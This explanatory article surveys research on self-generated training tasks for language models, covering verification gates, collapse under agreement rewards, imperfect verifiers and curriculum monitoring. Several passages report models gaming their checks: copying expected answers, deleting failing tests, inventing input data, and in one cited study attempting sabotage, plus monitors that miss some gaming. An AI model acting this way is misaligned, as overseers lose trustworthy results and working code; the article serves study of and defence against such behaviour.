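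A program runs the reference solution to confirm that it works. An agent then attempts the task in conversation with a simulated customer, without seeing the reference solution or the full task description. It makes several attempts in parallel and can retry after feedback. The program replays the agent's best attempt and the reference solution from the same starting state. If they lead to the same result and the attempt follows the airline's rules, the task is accepted. Otherwise, a language model examines the differences and decides whether to revise the task or look for a better attempt.

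In one example, a customer wants to cancel every reservation except one and then book a replacement flight. In the reference solution, the airline had to refuse one of the cancellations because part of the trip had already taken place. The agent looked up the flight and found that the airline had cancelled it, so the customer was entitled to cancel that reservation. The system corrected the task by substituting a flight that had landed. The second version was also wrong, because in its reference solution no replacement was available, although the customer could have accepted a connecting flight. The system changed the request to a direct flight, and the third version passed. A check that could only accept or reject tasks would have discarded this one at the first disagreement.

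Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of the tasks GRADUS accepted in the first round, 75% of those it recovered in the second and 83% of those it recovered in the third. This is consistent with hard tasks failing more often at first, and a single round would have lost many of them. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which generates tasks for computer-use agents, also sends candidates back for revision when they fail any of its five quality tests.

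Repair had a modest effect on the trained solver. Ping and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, which a larger Qwen model had built. They added the parts of the gate one at a time.

| Method of building the training set | Telecoms success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Keep the first attempt without verifying it | 65 ± 5 |
| Make parallel attempts and keep one that matches the reference result | 68 ± 2 |
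| Also retry attempts after feedback | 71 ± 4 |
| Also repair faulty tasks | 75 ± 2 |

Repairing tasks added four points, which is similar to the variation between runs. The whole gate added ten points, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for repair alone.

The full system raised the same Qwen model from 59% to 89% on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tests, and from 47% to 83% on CAR-Bench, which tests in-car assistants. For these results, Claude Opus 4.5 built the tasks and the Qwen model also went through reinforcement learning. With the larger Qwen model building the tasks and no reinforcement learning, the scores were 76% and 62%. In both cases, the solver learned from a stronger model's demonstrations and the planning stage ensured that the tasks covered many different rules, so the gains can't be credited to the gate alone.

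Each repair also gives a faulty task another chance to pass. The replay can't detect a mistake that the reference solution and the agent share. Ping and colleagues had two people independently review 137 tasks that had passed verification and that Opus 4.5 solved in at most five of eight attempts. Both reviewers accepted all 26 retail tasks and 70 of the 79 in-car tasks, but only 25 of the 32 airline tasks.

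## What happens when bad tasks are let in

A gate takes time to run, and a strict one rejects some sound tasks. A designer might therefore relax the gate and rely on the reward, assuming that a solver can't earn much from a task that makes no sense. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) tested this assumption by training the same model with and without a gate.

### Seven runs with and without a gate

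The generator and the solver are both Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights. As in *Absolute Zero*'s deduction puzzles, the generator writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The solver makes 16 attempts at each task and trains with GRPO.

The gate runs each program twice and admits the task if both runs finish without an error and give the same output. With the gate off, every response the system can parse enters the pool of training tasks.

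The runs also differed in their rewards. Some solvers earned 1 for matching Python's output and 0 otherwise. Others earned a reward equal to the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer, whether or not it was right. The generator's reward was 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate. Some runs measured s against Python's output and others against the output the generator claimed its program would give.

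To see whether the results depended on Python, Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in a tiny language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression has exactly one result. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, y)) gives 6 when x is 2 and y is 3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on separate test tasks.

| Generator's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python (%) | Tiny language (%) |
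|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| True output | True output | On | 71 | 61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

All four Python solvers ended below 1% with the gate off, far worse than the untrained model. Even the solvers that trained on agreement reached 67% in Python when the gate was on. In the tiny language, only the solvers that trained on agreement collapsed.

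### Agreeing on a wrong answer

An agreement reward favours whichever answer is most common. Suppose a program's true output is 12, but seven of the solver's 16 attempts give 12 and nine give 10. Each wrong attempt gets a reward of 9/16, or about 0.56, and each right one gets about 0.44, so the update makes 10 more likely. Once all 16 attempts give 10, they all get the maximum reward of 1. Every advantage is then zero, so this reward can't move the solver back towards 12.

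Pu and colleagues measured the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy. In the two ungated Python runs with this reward, the gap rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver's attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. After the solver had settled on shared wrong answers, bad tasks earned more reward than clean ones, so they didn't lose their influence.

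Training on agreement can also collapse when every task is sound. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-weight model on existing mathematics problems, using the most common of its 32 answers to each problem as the label. The model at first improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. On a set of 17,398 competition problems, its score peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, just as the agreement reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned full reward because the label was whatever answer the model gave most often.

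*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. Nearly all the settings tested eventually made the model worse. Combining the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps.

They also prove that, under majority voting, the probability of the leading answer to a problem approaches 1 if that answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. For example, if each round doubled the odds of an answer that starts at 60%, its probability would rise to 75%, 86% and then 92%. This training helps when the model's leading answers are mostly right and does harm when they are mostly wrong.

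The theorem explains the early gains better than the collapse. If the leading answers never changed, the model would keep the ones that were right. But in some of the runs by He and colleagues, hardly any rewards matched the truth by the end, and the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained gave the same answer to nearly every question. In both studies, correct leading answers must have been replaced by wrong ones during training.

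The number of problems also matters. In the experiments by He and colleagues, training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more collapsed. Training on 32 problems whose majority answer was almost always wrong still improved the model's scores on other tests. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon agrees with itself on every problem in a small set and then has nothing more to learn from it, while a steady supply of new problems keeps rewarding the general habit of agreeing. If that is right, an agreement reward is risky in self-play, which is meant to keep supplying new problems.

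In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, taking the labels from a fixed copy of the original model kept training stable and gave about the same final performance. Training on only the easiest third of the problems considerably delayed the collapse.

### Tasks with no single right output

The ungated Python solvers that trained on the true output failed for a different reason. If a program puts three words in a set and prints them as a list, the list can come out in up to six orders, because Python doesn't fix the order of words in a set. Even a solver that traces the program perfectly can only guess which order counts as correct. Without the gate, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, the display of decimals or side effects, so the reward no longer gave the solver much information.

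The gate catches most such programs, but not all. If the six orders were equally likely, two runs would give the same list one time in six, and the program would pass.

The generator's reward encouraged these programs, because 1 − s is highest when the solver always fails. *Absolute Zero* avoids this by giving no reward for a task that no attempt solves, but the formula in *Survive or Collapse* has no such exception. Adding one might have reduced the damage.

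An uninformative reward explains why a solver would stop improving, but not why its accuracy would fall from 14% to 0.2%. The generator and solver share weights, so training the generator to write confusing programs may also have damaged the solver. None of the seven runs separates the two effects.

### A generator that knew the right answers

Two of the ungated runs with an agreement reward differed only in the generator's reward. In Python, the solver collapsed in fewer steps when the generator's reward used the true output than when it used the generator's own claim. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and explain that access to the true output leads the generator to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge sooner. The solver's reward still depends only on agreement, so the solver gets no signal from the true output.

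This explanation is hard to reconcile with the gated runs. The gate also limits training to clean programs, yet the same two rewards gave a stable 67% in those runs. The tiny-language results don't show greater damage either, since the solver whose generator used the true output ended at 38% and the other at 18%. With one pair of runs in each language, the difference in speed could be partly chance.

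### Letting some failed programs through

Real gates usually block some bad tasks and admit others, so Pu and colleagues also tested leaky gates. They used the combination in which neither role's reward depended on the true output. Programs that passed the gate entered the pool as before, and each program that failed entered with a fixed probability, called the leak rate. They tested leak rates of 0, 5, 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100%.

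The share of bad tasks in training depends on the generator's failure rate as well as the leak rate. At a 5% leak rate, about 5% of the admitted tasks are bad if half of the generator's programs fail, and 31% are bad if 90% fail.

With no leak, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks was 0.16. A 5% leak raised it to 0.44, but accuracy on separate output-prediction tasks fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. That accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% leak but dropped to 0.4% at 40%. For this model and this kind of task, accuracy therefore collapses somewhere between 20% and 40%, and no run tested the rates in between.

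The solver's average score across several kinds of test hid the collapse. With a 40% leak, the solver could no longer do the task it had trained on, but its average was 32.9%, slightly above the starting value of 31.3%. The average fell below that value only at a 70% leak.

These leaks were present from the first step, so early damage might have caused the later failures. To test this, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy followed the strict run's until step 400. By step 450 it had dropped to 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strict run, and at step 500 it was 48.1%, compared with 68.6%.

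They conclude that loosening the gate doesn't help even after the model has stabilised. This is odd because the same 5% leak did almost no harm when it was there from the start. Perhaps a model trained only on clean tasks is more easily disrupted by bad ones. Runs with the same settings may also vary by 20 points, in which case single runs can't locate the point of collapse very precisely.

### Running out of new tasks

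The strict gate prevented collapse, but the supply of new tasks still fell to about one per step late in training, while the solver trained on eight per step. The generator wrote 128 candidates per step, and only about 0.7% of them entered the pool.

When both rewards used the true output, the solver learned quickly for the first 160 steps, while new tasks were arriving. It then improved more slowly by practising on old tasks, and stopped improving at about step 440.

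Letting more bad tasks through the gate didn't fix the shortage of accepted tasks. The share of the generator's output that entered the pool stayed flat for leaks of up to 20% and rose only after training had collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the requirement that tasks match the solver's level, not to the test for working programs. They suggest changing the curriculum or occasionally adding outside tasks.

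### How much credit the gate deserves

*Survive or Collapse* concludes that a strict gate keeps training stable whatever the reward, and that no reward can do so without one. The Python results fit this well, but those from the tiny language don't. With the gate off in the tiny language, solvers trained on the true output stayed near their starting level, while those trained on agreement collapsed, so the outcome depended on the reward. The test had 150 expressions, so the standard error is about 4 points, and a score of 58% without the gate is practically the same as 60% with it.

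Every task seems to need one definite answer. The gate ensured this in Python, but in the tiny language the interpreter already did, so a solver trained on the true output did not need the gate.

The gate is also much weaker than the ones in the previous section. It checks only that a program runs and repeats its output, which are the first two of the eight tests for the lamp task. That is enough for output prediction, where the program's output is correct by definition. But the gate would admit the second-largest-number task with the generator's faulty solution, which gives the same wrong answer both times. The experiment therefore can't show how training would go with a check that contradicts the written instruction.

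Even a very strict check doesn't guarantee useful tasks. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, Lean verified every proof, but the generator still gradually began producing convoluted theorems.

The gated runs with an agreement reward may also have been too short to collapse. No run lasted more than 700 steps, and each step used eight tasks, so a run covered at most 5,600 tasks. Shafayat and colleagues' solver trained on 16 problems per step and had trained on between 6,400 and 9,600 by the time its score peaked. It eventually collapsed even though its problems were sound. This is only a rough comparison because the models and subjects differ.

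Finally, all seven combinations used one small model. When He and colleagues trained seven models on majority votes with the same settings, the time to collapse ranged from 14 to 195 steps, so a threshold measured on one of them would be little help in predicting thresholds for the others.

### Wrong verdicts on a fixed set of tasks

Studies of faulty checks on fixed tasks are more reassuring. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a check by two numbers, the share t of correct attempts that pass and the share f of wrong attempts that pass. The difference between them is called Youden's index:

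J = t − f

This number matters because GRPO compares passing attempts with failing ones. Given one correct and one wrong attempt at the same task, training moves the model the right way if the correct attempt passes and the wrong one fails, which has probability t(1 − f). It moves the model the wrong way if the verdicts are reversed, which has probability f(1 − t). The difference between these probabilities is t − f.

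If a check passes 90% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones, then when it scores one correct and one wrong attempt, training favors the correct one 63% of the time and the wrong one 3% of the time. J is the difference, 0.6. If the check passes 40% of correct attempts and 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.2 and training makes the model worse.

In the model of Rad and colleagues, the share p of wrong attempts changes at the rate

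dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where t now stands for time, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J alone determines the direction. As long as J is positive, errors in the check slow learning down but don't change where it ends. Experiments with a 3-billion-weight model on Python tasks, with errors added on purpose, showed the predicted reversal around J = 0.

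Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short programming problems and sometimes reversed the verdicts for a whole group of attempts. In the first version of the paper, they reported that error rates up to 15% lowered performance by at most 2 percentage points. In a revised version, they found that an 8-billion-weight model lost less than 1 point at error rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%. They add that the true losses could be larger and that the results don't establish a safe threshold.

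These errors do unusually little harm because the system draws them anew each time a problem comes up. At an error rate of 15%, the update from a problem points in the right direction 85% of the time and in the opposite direction 15% of the time, so on average it keeps 70% of its strength (J = 0.7). A faulty answer key produces the same error every time, so the errors never cancel out.

When Plesner and colleagues used language models as judges instead, the errors were no longer random. A solver trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a peak score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with a correct check. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the solver peaked at 0.704 and then got worse, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. There was only one training run per judge.

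Errors that stay the same also do more damage in other experiments. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined supposedly wrong mathematics answers that earlier work had used to argue that models can learn from bad labels. At least 16% were correct. Once they removed these, accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the labels were wrong and by 9.8% when all were.

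Of 600 human-written examples of turning questions into database queries, 372 contained errors. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected versions.

Tolerance for wrong labels also varies by model and subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, replacing up to 30% of labels made little difference. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels, but got worse on graph problems with 50% wrong labels.

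An average error rate can also hide the one error that matters. Suppose a check passes 95% of correct programs and rejects nearly every ordinary bug, but always passes a lookup table. Its overall J is high when lookup tables are rare, but J for correct programs against lookup tables is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so training slightly favours the lookup table. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested different patterns of error on a simple task and found that some only delayed learning, while others stopped or reversed it. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted which would happen.

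Zhang's weak tests are the harmless kind. They were too lenient but still separated right from wrong on average, so J was positive. As the theory predicts, false passes didn't become more common. But in two of the three model families they didn't disappear either, even when training lasted twice as long.

Another option is to adjust the rewards for known error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models false passes and false rejections with separate error rates and reports that correcting for them improves training. When Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections with half the labels wrong, it did no better than ordinary GRPO. The correction assumes that errors are random, but the errors in their labels depended on the question.

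### Why a loop may tolerate fewer errors

Pu and colleagues argue that self-play tolerates fewer errors than these studies suggest. They treat the gate as a check on tasks that lets through every working program and a share of failed programs equal to the leak rate. At a 40% leak rate, J is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, well above zero, but the solver still collapsed.

Rad and colleagues define J for verdicts on attempts, not for the admission of tasks, so a 15% error rate in verdicts isn't comparable to a 15% leak in a gate. The solver in the leak experiment had no check on its attempts and was rewarded only for agreement among them. If 15 of its 16 attempts share a wrong answer, each of them earns 15/16 and the one correct attempt earns 1/16. The reward then favours the wrong answer, much as a check with a negative J would, so the collapse doesn't contradict the theory.

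There is still good reason to expect a loop to be more fragile than a fixed set of tasks. The share of broken tasks in a fixed set can't grow, but the generator's reward can increase it in a loop, because a broken task looks like a hard one. Suppose 5% of the generator's tasks are broken at first, and each round of training multiplies the odds of writing one by 1.5. After ten rounds, about 75% would be broken.

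The errors are also more likely to match answers the solver already tends to give. Zhu and Kang took wrong labels from a model and then trained the same model on them. During training, it earned an average reward 149% higher on those labels than on correct ones. The same is likely when a generator and a solver share weights.

Bad tasks also stay in the pool, which holds up to 16,384 tasks in *Survive or Collapse*. The solver trains on old tasks as well as new ones, so a faulty task can reinforce the same error many times. No run trained a solver on a fixed copy of the pool containing bad tasks, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the self-generation loop and how much from the bad tasks.

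## Watching a curriculum while it runs

An admission gate tests tasks one at a time, so it can't show that the pool is becoming repetitive, or that the solver has found a way around a check that looked sound when the task was admitted. The training reward isn't enough to detect these problems, because it rises both when the solver improves and when it games the check. A designer therefore also needs measurements that aren't used in the reward.

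### Six measurements

| Measure | What it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Visible against hidden pass rate | A growing gap means that more attempts pass without doing the task, or that the hidden tests reject sound work | Stop admitting tasks and read attempts that pass one set of tests and fail the other |
| Reward against independently checked accuracy | A growing gap means that the answer key or vote is wrong | Have a source outside the loop answer a sample of tasks, then correct the labels |
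| Share of candidates admitted | A fall means that suitable tasks are running out, and a sudden rise may mean that the generator has found a way through the gate | After a fall, add outside material; after a rise, inspect the new tasks |
| Variety of tasks | Whether new tasks need different methods from earlier ones | Compare new tasks with the whole history and penalise repeats |
| Spread of success rates | Whether tasks still produce both passes and fails | Adjust the difficulty, and check tasks near 0 for defects and tasks near 1 for shortcuts |
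| Results on an outside test set | Whether ability is growing beyond the loop's own tasks | Read each subject separately and never use the set for selection |

Hidden tests may contain the generator's own mistakes, so they can't replace an independent check of accuracy. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) reran *R-Zero* in several versions. In every version, the share of the generator's answers that were correct fell, from 56–81% in the first iteration to about 32–39% in the last.

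The outside test set needs the most protection, because using it to choose a checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved at one stage of training) inflates the chosen checkpoint's score. Suppose a designer tests ten checkpoints on 200 problems each, and all ten have a true score of 50%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 55% by luck. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps selection separate from final scoring. It tests AI agents that write training data for another model, and the agents choose a checkpoint before they see any official result.

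### A log with four checkpoints

The invented log below is for a loop that generates coding tasks. The reward depends on tests that the solver can see. At each checkpoint, the designer also runs hidden tests on one attempt at each of 400 recent tasks. All figures are percentages.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible pass rate (the training reward) | 48 | 56 | 69 | 83 |
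| Hidden pass rate | 41 | 43 | 34 | 22 |
| Candidates admitted | 12 | 13 | 20 | 31 |
| Admitted tasks that repeat an earlier one | 8 | 10 | 24 | 45 |
| Groups of eight attempts with both passes and fails | 78 | 80 | 66 | 45 |
| Outside test: coding | 40 | 43 | 38 | 30 |
| Outside test: mathematics | 50 | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| Outside test: reading | 45 | 45 | 48 | 50 |
| Outside average | 45 | 46 | 46 | 45 |

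The reward alone misleadingly suggests steady progress, and the outside average misleadingly suggests that little is happening. Real improvement would raise the hidden pass rate and the coding score along with the reward. Harder tasks would lower both the visible and hidden pass rates. If the solver had stalled, neither rate would change much. If the range of tasks had only narrowed, the hidden pass rate would stay high, because the solver would become good at the few kinds of task it saw.

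This pattern suggests both gaming and narrowing. If every attempt that passes the hidden tests also passes the visible ones, false passes make up 15% of the rewarded attempts at checkpoint 1 and 73% at checkpoint 4. Meanwhile, the generator has converged on a type of task that passes the gate easily, so the gate admits more candidates, and nearly half of them are repeats.

The drop in hidden passes from 43% to 34% is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even before checkpoint 4. The average stays flat because gains of 5 points each in mathematics and reading offset the 13-point fall in coding after checkpoint 2. An average also hid the collapse in one of Pu and colleagues' leaky-gate runs.

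### What to do, in order

1. **Stop admission.** The designer also pauses updates to both models, so that faulty tasks don't do more damage during the investigation.
2. **Inspect the most rewarded tasks by hand.** Suppose 26 of the top 30 ask for totals from a data file, and the solver has been copying the expected totals from a file left in its folder. A random sample of other tasks then shows how far the problem extends.
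3. **Repair the check.** The new version uses fresh data and keeps the expected totals out of the solver's reach. The designer runs it on saved attempts, where it should reject the copied answers and accept the sound programs.
4. **Remove affected tasks.** This means applying the repaired check to the whole pool, including tasks that nobody has read. It also means deleting gamed attempts saved as training examples and faulty tasks that the generator sees in its prompt.
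5. **Return to an earlier checkpoint.** Deleting a task doesn't remove what the solver learned from it, and the generator's weights also need restoring.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint before repairing the check would probably just repeat the run. Checkpoint 2 has the best coding score, but 23% of its rewarded attempts are false passes. If those include copied answers, checkpoint 1 is safer, since a few gamed examples were enough to start widespread gaming in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments.

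Gaming can also affect behaviour outside the tasks where the solver learned it. Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, gave a model knowledge of gaming strategies and trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to game the environments, and it also cooperated with malicious actors and attempted sabotage, including in the code for the paper. Because the researchers supplied the strategies, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, but it is a reason not to simply continue training a solver that has learned to game its tasks.

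Saving every checkpoint makes it possible to keep the best version instead of the last one. In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended with a lower one. The rest tied their best score, since by definition none could end higher.

While repairing the check, a designer can also respond to individual attempts that game it. *Steering RL Training* describes a Qwen model that learned to game its tests within about 100 steps and then did so 79% of the time. The researchers used a monitor to flag gamed attempts, and either penalised them or left them out of the update.

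Suppose one of eight attempts in a GRPO group is a real solution, three are gamed and four fail, and the monitor flags two of the gamed ones. If flagged attempts get a reward of 0, they have an advantage of −0.58 and become less likely. If the system leaves them out, this group doesn't directly change how likely they are. Under either rule, the unflagged gamed attempt gets the same positive advantage as the real solution (+1.73 with zero reward for flagged attempts, +1.41 with them left out). Training can therefore favour kinds of gaming that the monitor fails to flag.

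### Narrowing that word counts miss

*R-Zero* penalises repetition, but *R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) found that the penalty fell during training while repetition rose. The penalty compares each question only with others in the same batch, so the generator can reuse questions from earlier iterations. It also compares wording, so it treats a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as different from one about cars and wheels, even if the same equations solve both. When GPT-4o compared new questions with the three closest earlier questions, the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

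Narrowing can happen very early. In the *R-Zero* runs by Dineen and colleagues, nearly all of it took place between the first and second iterations. For the model with 8 billion weights, average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 71% to 92%, meaning most questions had become too easy. Measures of wording overlap and of novelty both stayed flat.

A variety measure can rise just because the questions get longer, since longer text contains more distinct word pairs. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* tracked the variety of two-word sequences in *R-Zero*'s questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then recovered, but the questions had become much longer. Plotting question length next to variety would make this visible.

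### Three ways to keep tasks varied

*R-Diverse* gives the generator's reward a memory. A coding model turns each question into a short program that solves it, with generic variable names, and a second model represents the program as a list of numbers. The system compares these numbers with those of all stored questions from earlier iterations. If m is the similarity to the closest one and a is the average similarity, the penalty is

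0.5 × max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, a − 0.25)

A question with m = 0.9 and a = 0.35 loses 0.25. Earlier questions make up 30% of the solver's training set.

Vocabulary dropout, the method of Dineen and colleagues, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the generator's vocabulary for each batch, except for symbols needed for formatting. The generator can't depend on a stock template, because some of the template's words will often be unavailable.

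The system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* puts up to five human-written examples in the generator's prompt. It draws them from a subset of about 2,300 or 11,600 examples (1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000). The solver also trains on these examples.

The table compares each remedy with *R-Zero*, using average scores for models with 4 and 8 billion weights. The benchmarks differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

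| Remedy | 4B: *R-Zero* | 4B: with remedy | 8B: *R-Zero* | 8B: with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Diverse*, after five iterations | 42.9 | 52.6 | 53.1 | 56.5 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 25% blocked | 38.3 | 36.5 | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| Human examples, 5% of the collection | 48.2 | 50.7 | 53.7 | 56.7 |

*R-Diverse* has its largest lead over *R-Zero* with the smaller model, mainly because *R-Zero* had collapsed by the fifth iteration. Its lead over *R-Zero*'s best scores is 3.5 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. The smaller model's score fell from 52.6 to 49.6 without the memory component, and from 52.6 to 50.5 when *R-Diverse* compared wording instead of programs.

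Li and colleagues also tested solvers from different iterations on the same questions, grading them against GPT-4o's answers. The first solver got 55.0% of the first iteration's questions right and 41.0% of the fifth's, while the last solver got 60.5% and 50.5%. The questions had become harder and the solver had improved, as should happen in a working curriculum.

The evidence for vocabulary dropout is mixed. Three small competition sets account for about 3.7 of the 4.4 points that the larger model gained. The smaller model did worse with dropout unless the blocked share was reduced to 15%, where it scored 39.3. Dropout raised the share of the larger model's questions within the target band from 6.4% to 17.6%, but GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the answers to only 23% of those questions, compared with 32% without dropout. The number of questions in the band with answers it agreed with doubled,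 from 163 to 325, while the number of others in the band tripled.

To test the effect of the questions without the faulty labels, Dineen and colleagues kept only questions whose answers GPT-5 mini confirmed and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. It scored 41.3 when trained on the dropout questions and 38.2 when trained on the ordinary ones. The dropout set may also have been larger, so variety might not explain the whole difference.

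The solver practises on the human examples, so the gain from them isn't purely due to variety either. On the same benchmarks, *SPICE*, which uses documents instead of human-written questions, scored 51.4 with the smaller model, higher than the 5% version, and 55.4 with the larger model, lower than the 5% version.

How the generator uses examples seems to matter as much as having them. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 requests under each of several conditions and estimated the effective number of distinct kinds. Without examples, the most varied of four models reached 12.0. A pool of 175 human-written requests scored 20.0, and a method that drew on the whole pool reached 29.1. Methods that expanded on one or a few examples stayed closer to the pool's score. The study tested only generation, so it doesn't show whether the variety would last through training.

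### Whether a new round has anything to teach

Varied tasks can still be useless for training, just as random text is. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a loop keeps improving only if the learnable information in its data grows from one iteration to the next. Learnable information is structure that a model with limited size and computing time can pick up and reuse. This group is different from those behind *Explorer-Zero* and *SPICE*.

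They estimate it by training a model on the generated data and adding up, over all the pieces of text,

prediction error when first seen − prediction error after training

Error is low from the start on a familiar template and stays high on random text, so both score close to zero. Unfamiliar text with a regular pattern scores high because the error starts high and then falls.

In small experiments with *Absolute Zero*'s three types of puzzle, this measure fluctuated sharply instead of rising. This result fits the argument, but it doesn't show that a loop would keep improving if its information rose steadily. Liu and colleagues accept that the measure can't replace task accuracy, because some learnable structure is irrelevant to the task, and that the method behind it is not yet widely validated.

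Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a simpler comparison as a warning signal. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then measure how much worse it predicts those from the next:

gain = average error on the new round − average error on the previous round

In a 15-round run of *R-Zero* on a 4-billion-parameter model, the gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and the decline began in round 9. Reward variance, entropy and two measures of variety gave no clear warning. Wang and colleagues propose stopping when the gain stays below 10% of its first value for two rounds in a row. This rule could have ended the run in round 4 at the earliest, when the solver's accuracy was highest.

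A gain near zero is a good reason to inspect the loop, but a positive gain doesn't show that the loop is working well. Garbled questions and new kinds of wrong answers would also be hard for the small model to predict, so they would count as new information too.

### What developers report about their own audits

Outsiders can't inspect most of the environments in which AI companies train their models, so much of the evidence about gaming in them comes from the companies themselves. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, published after August 2026, Anthropic says that it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's announcements, Anthropic also paused its highest-risk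 reinforcement learning and planned to have METR independently review the incidents.

This is Anthropic's own account of its work. A reader can't tell from the statement how many environments encouraged bad behaviour, how the company found them, or whether gaming became rarer after the repairs. The planned METR review concerns the incidents and is not an audit of the training tasks.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, give more figures on the models than on the tasks. An early 2026 card from Anthropic has sections on reward hacking and on a review of training data. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed 37.5% of impossible coding problems in a test without special instructions and 20.0% when told not to, both lower than the rates for earlier models. The summary also lists behaviour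 such as deleting failing tests and inventing input data.

Those tests were separate from the training environments. A model might game 20% of impossible problems whether it had trained on a few faulty tasks or many, so an outsider can't judge from that rate how well the company audited its tasks. They would need to know how many environments the company examined, what share accepted a trivial solution, and how often the model gamed them before and after repair.
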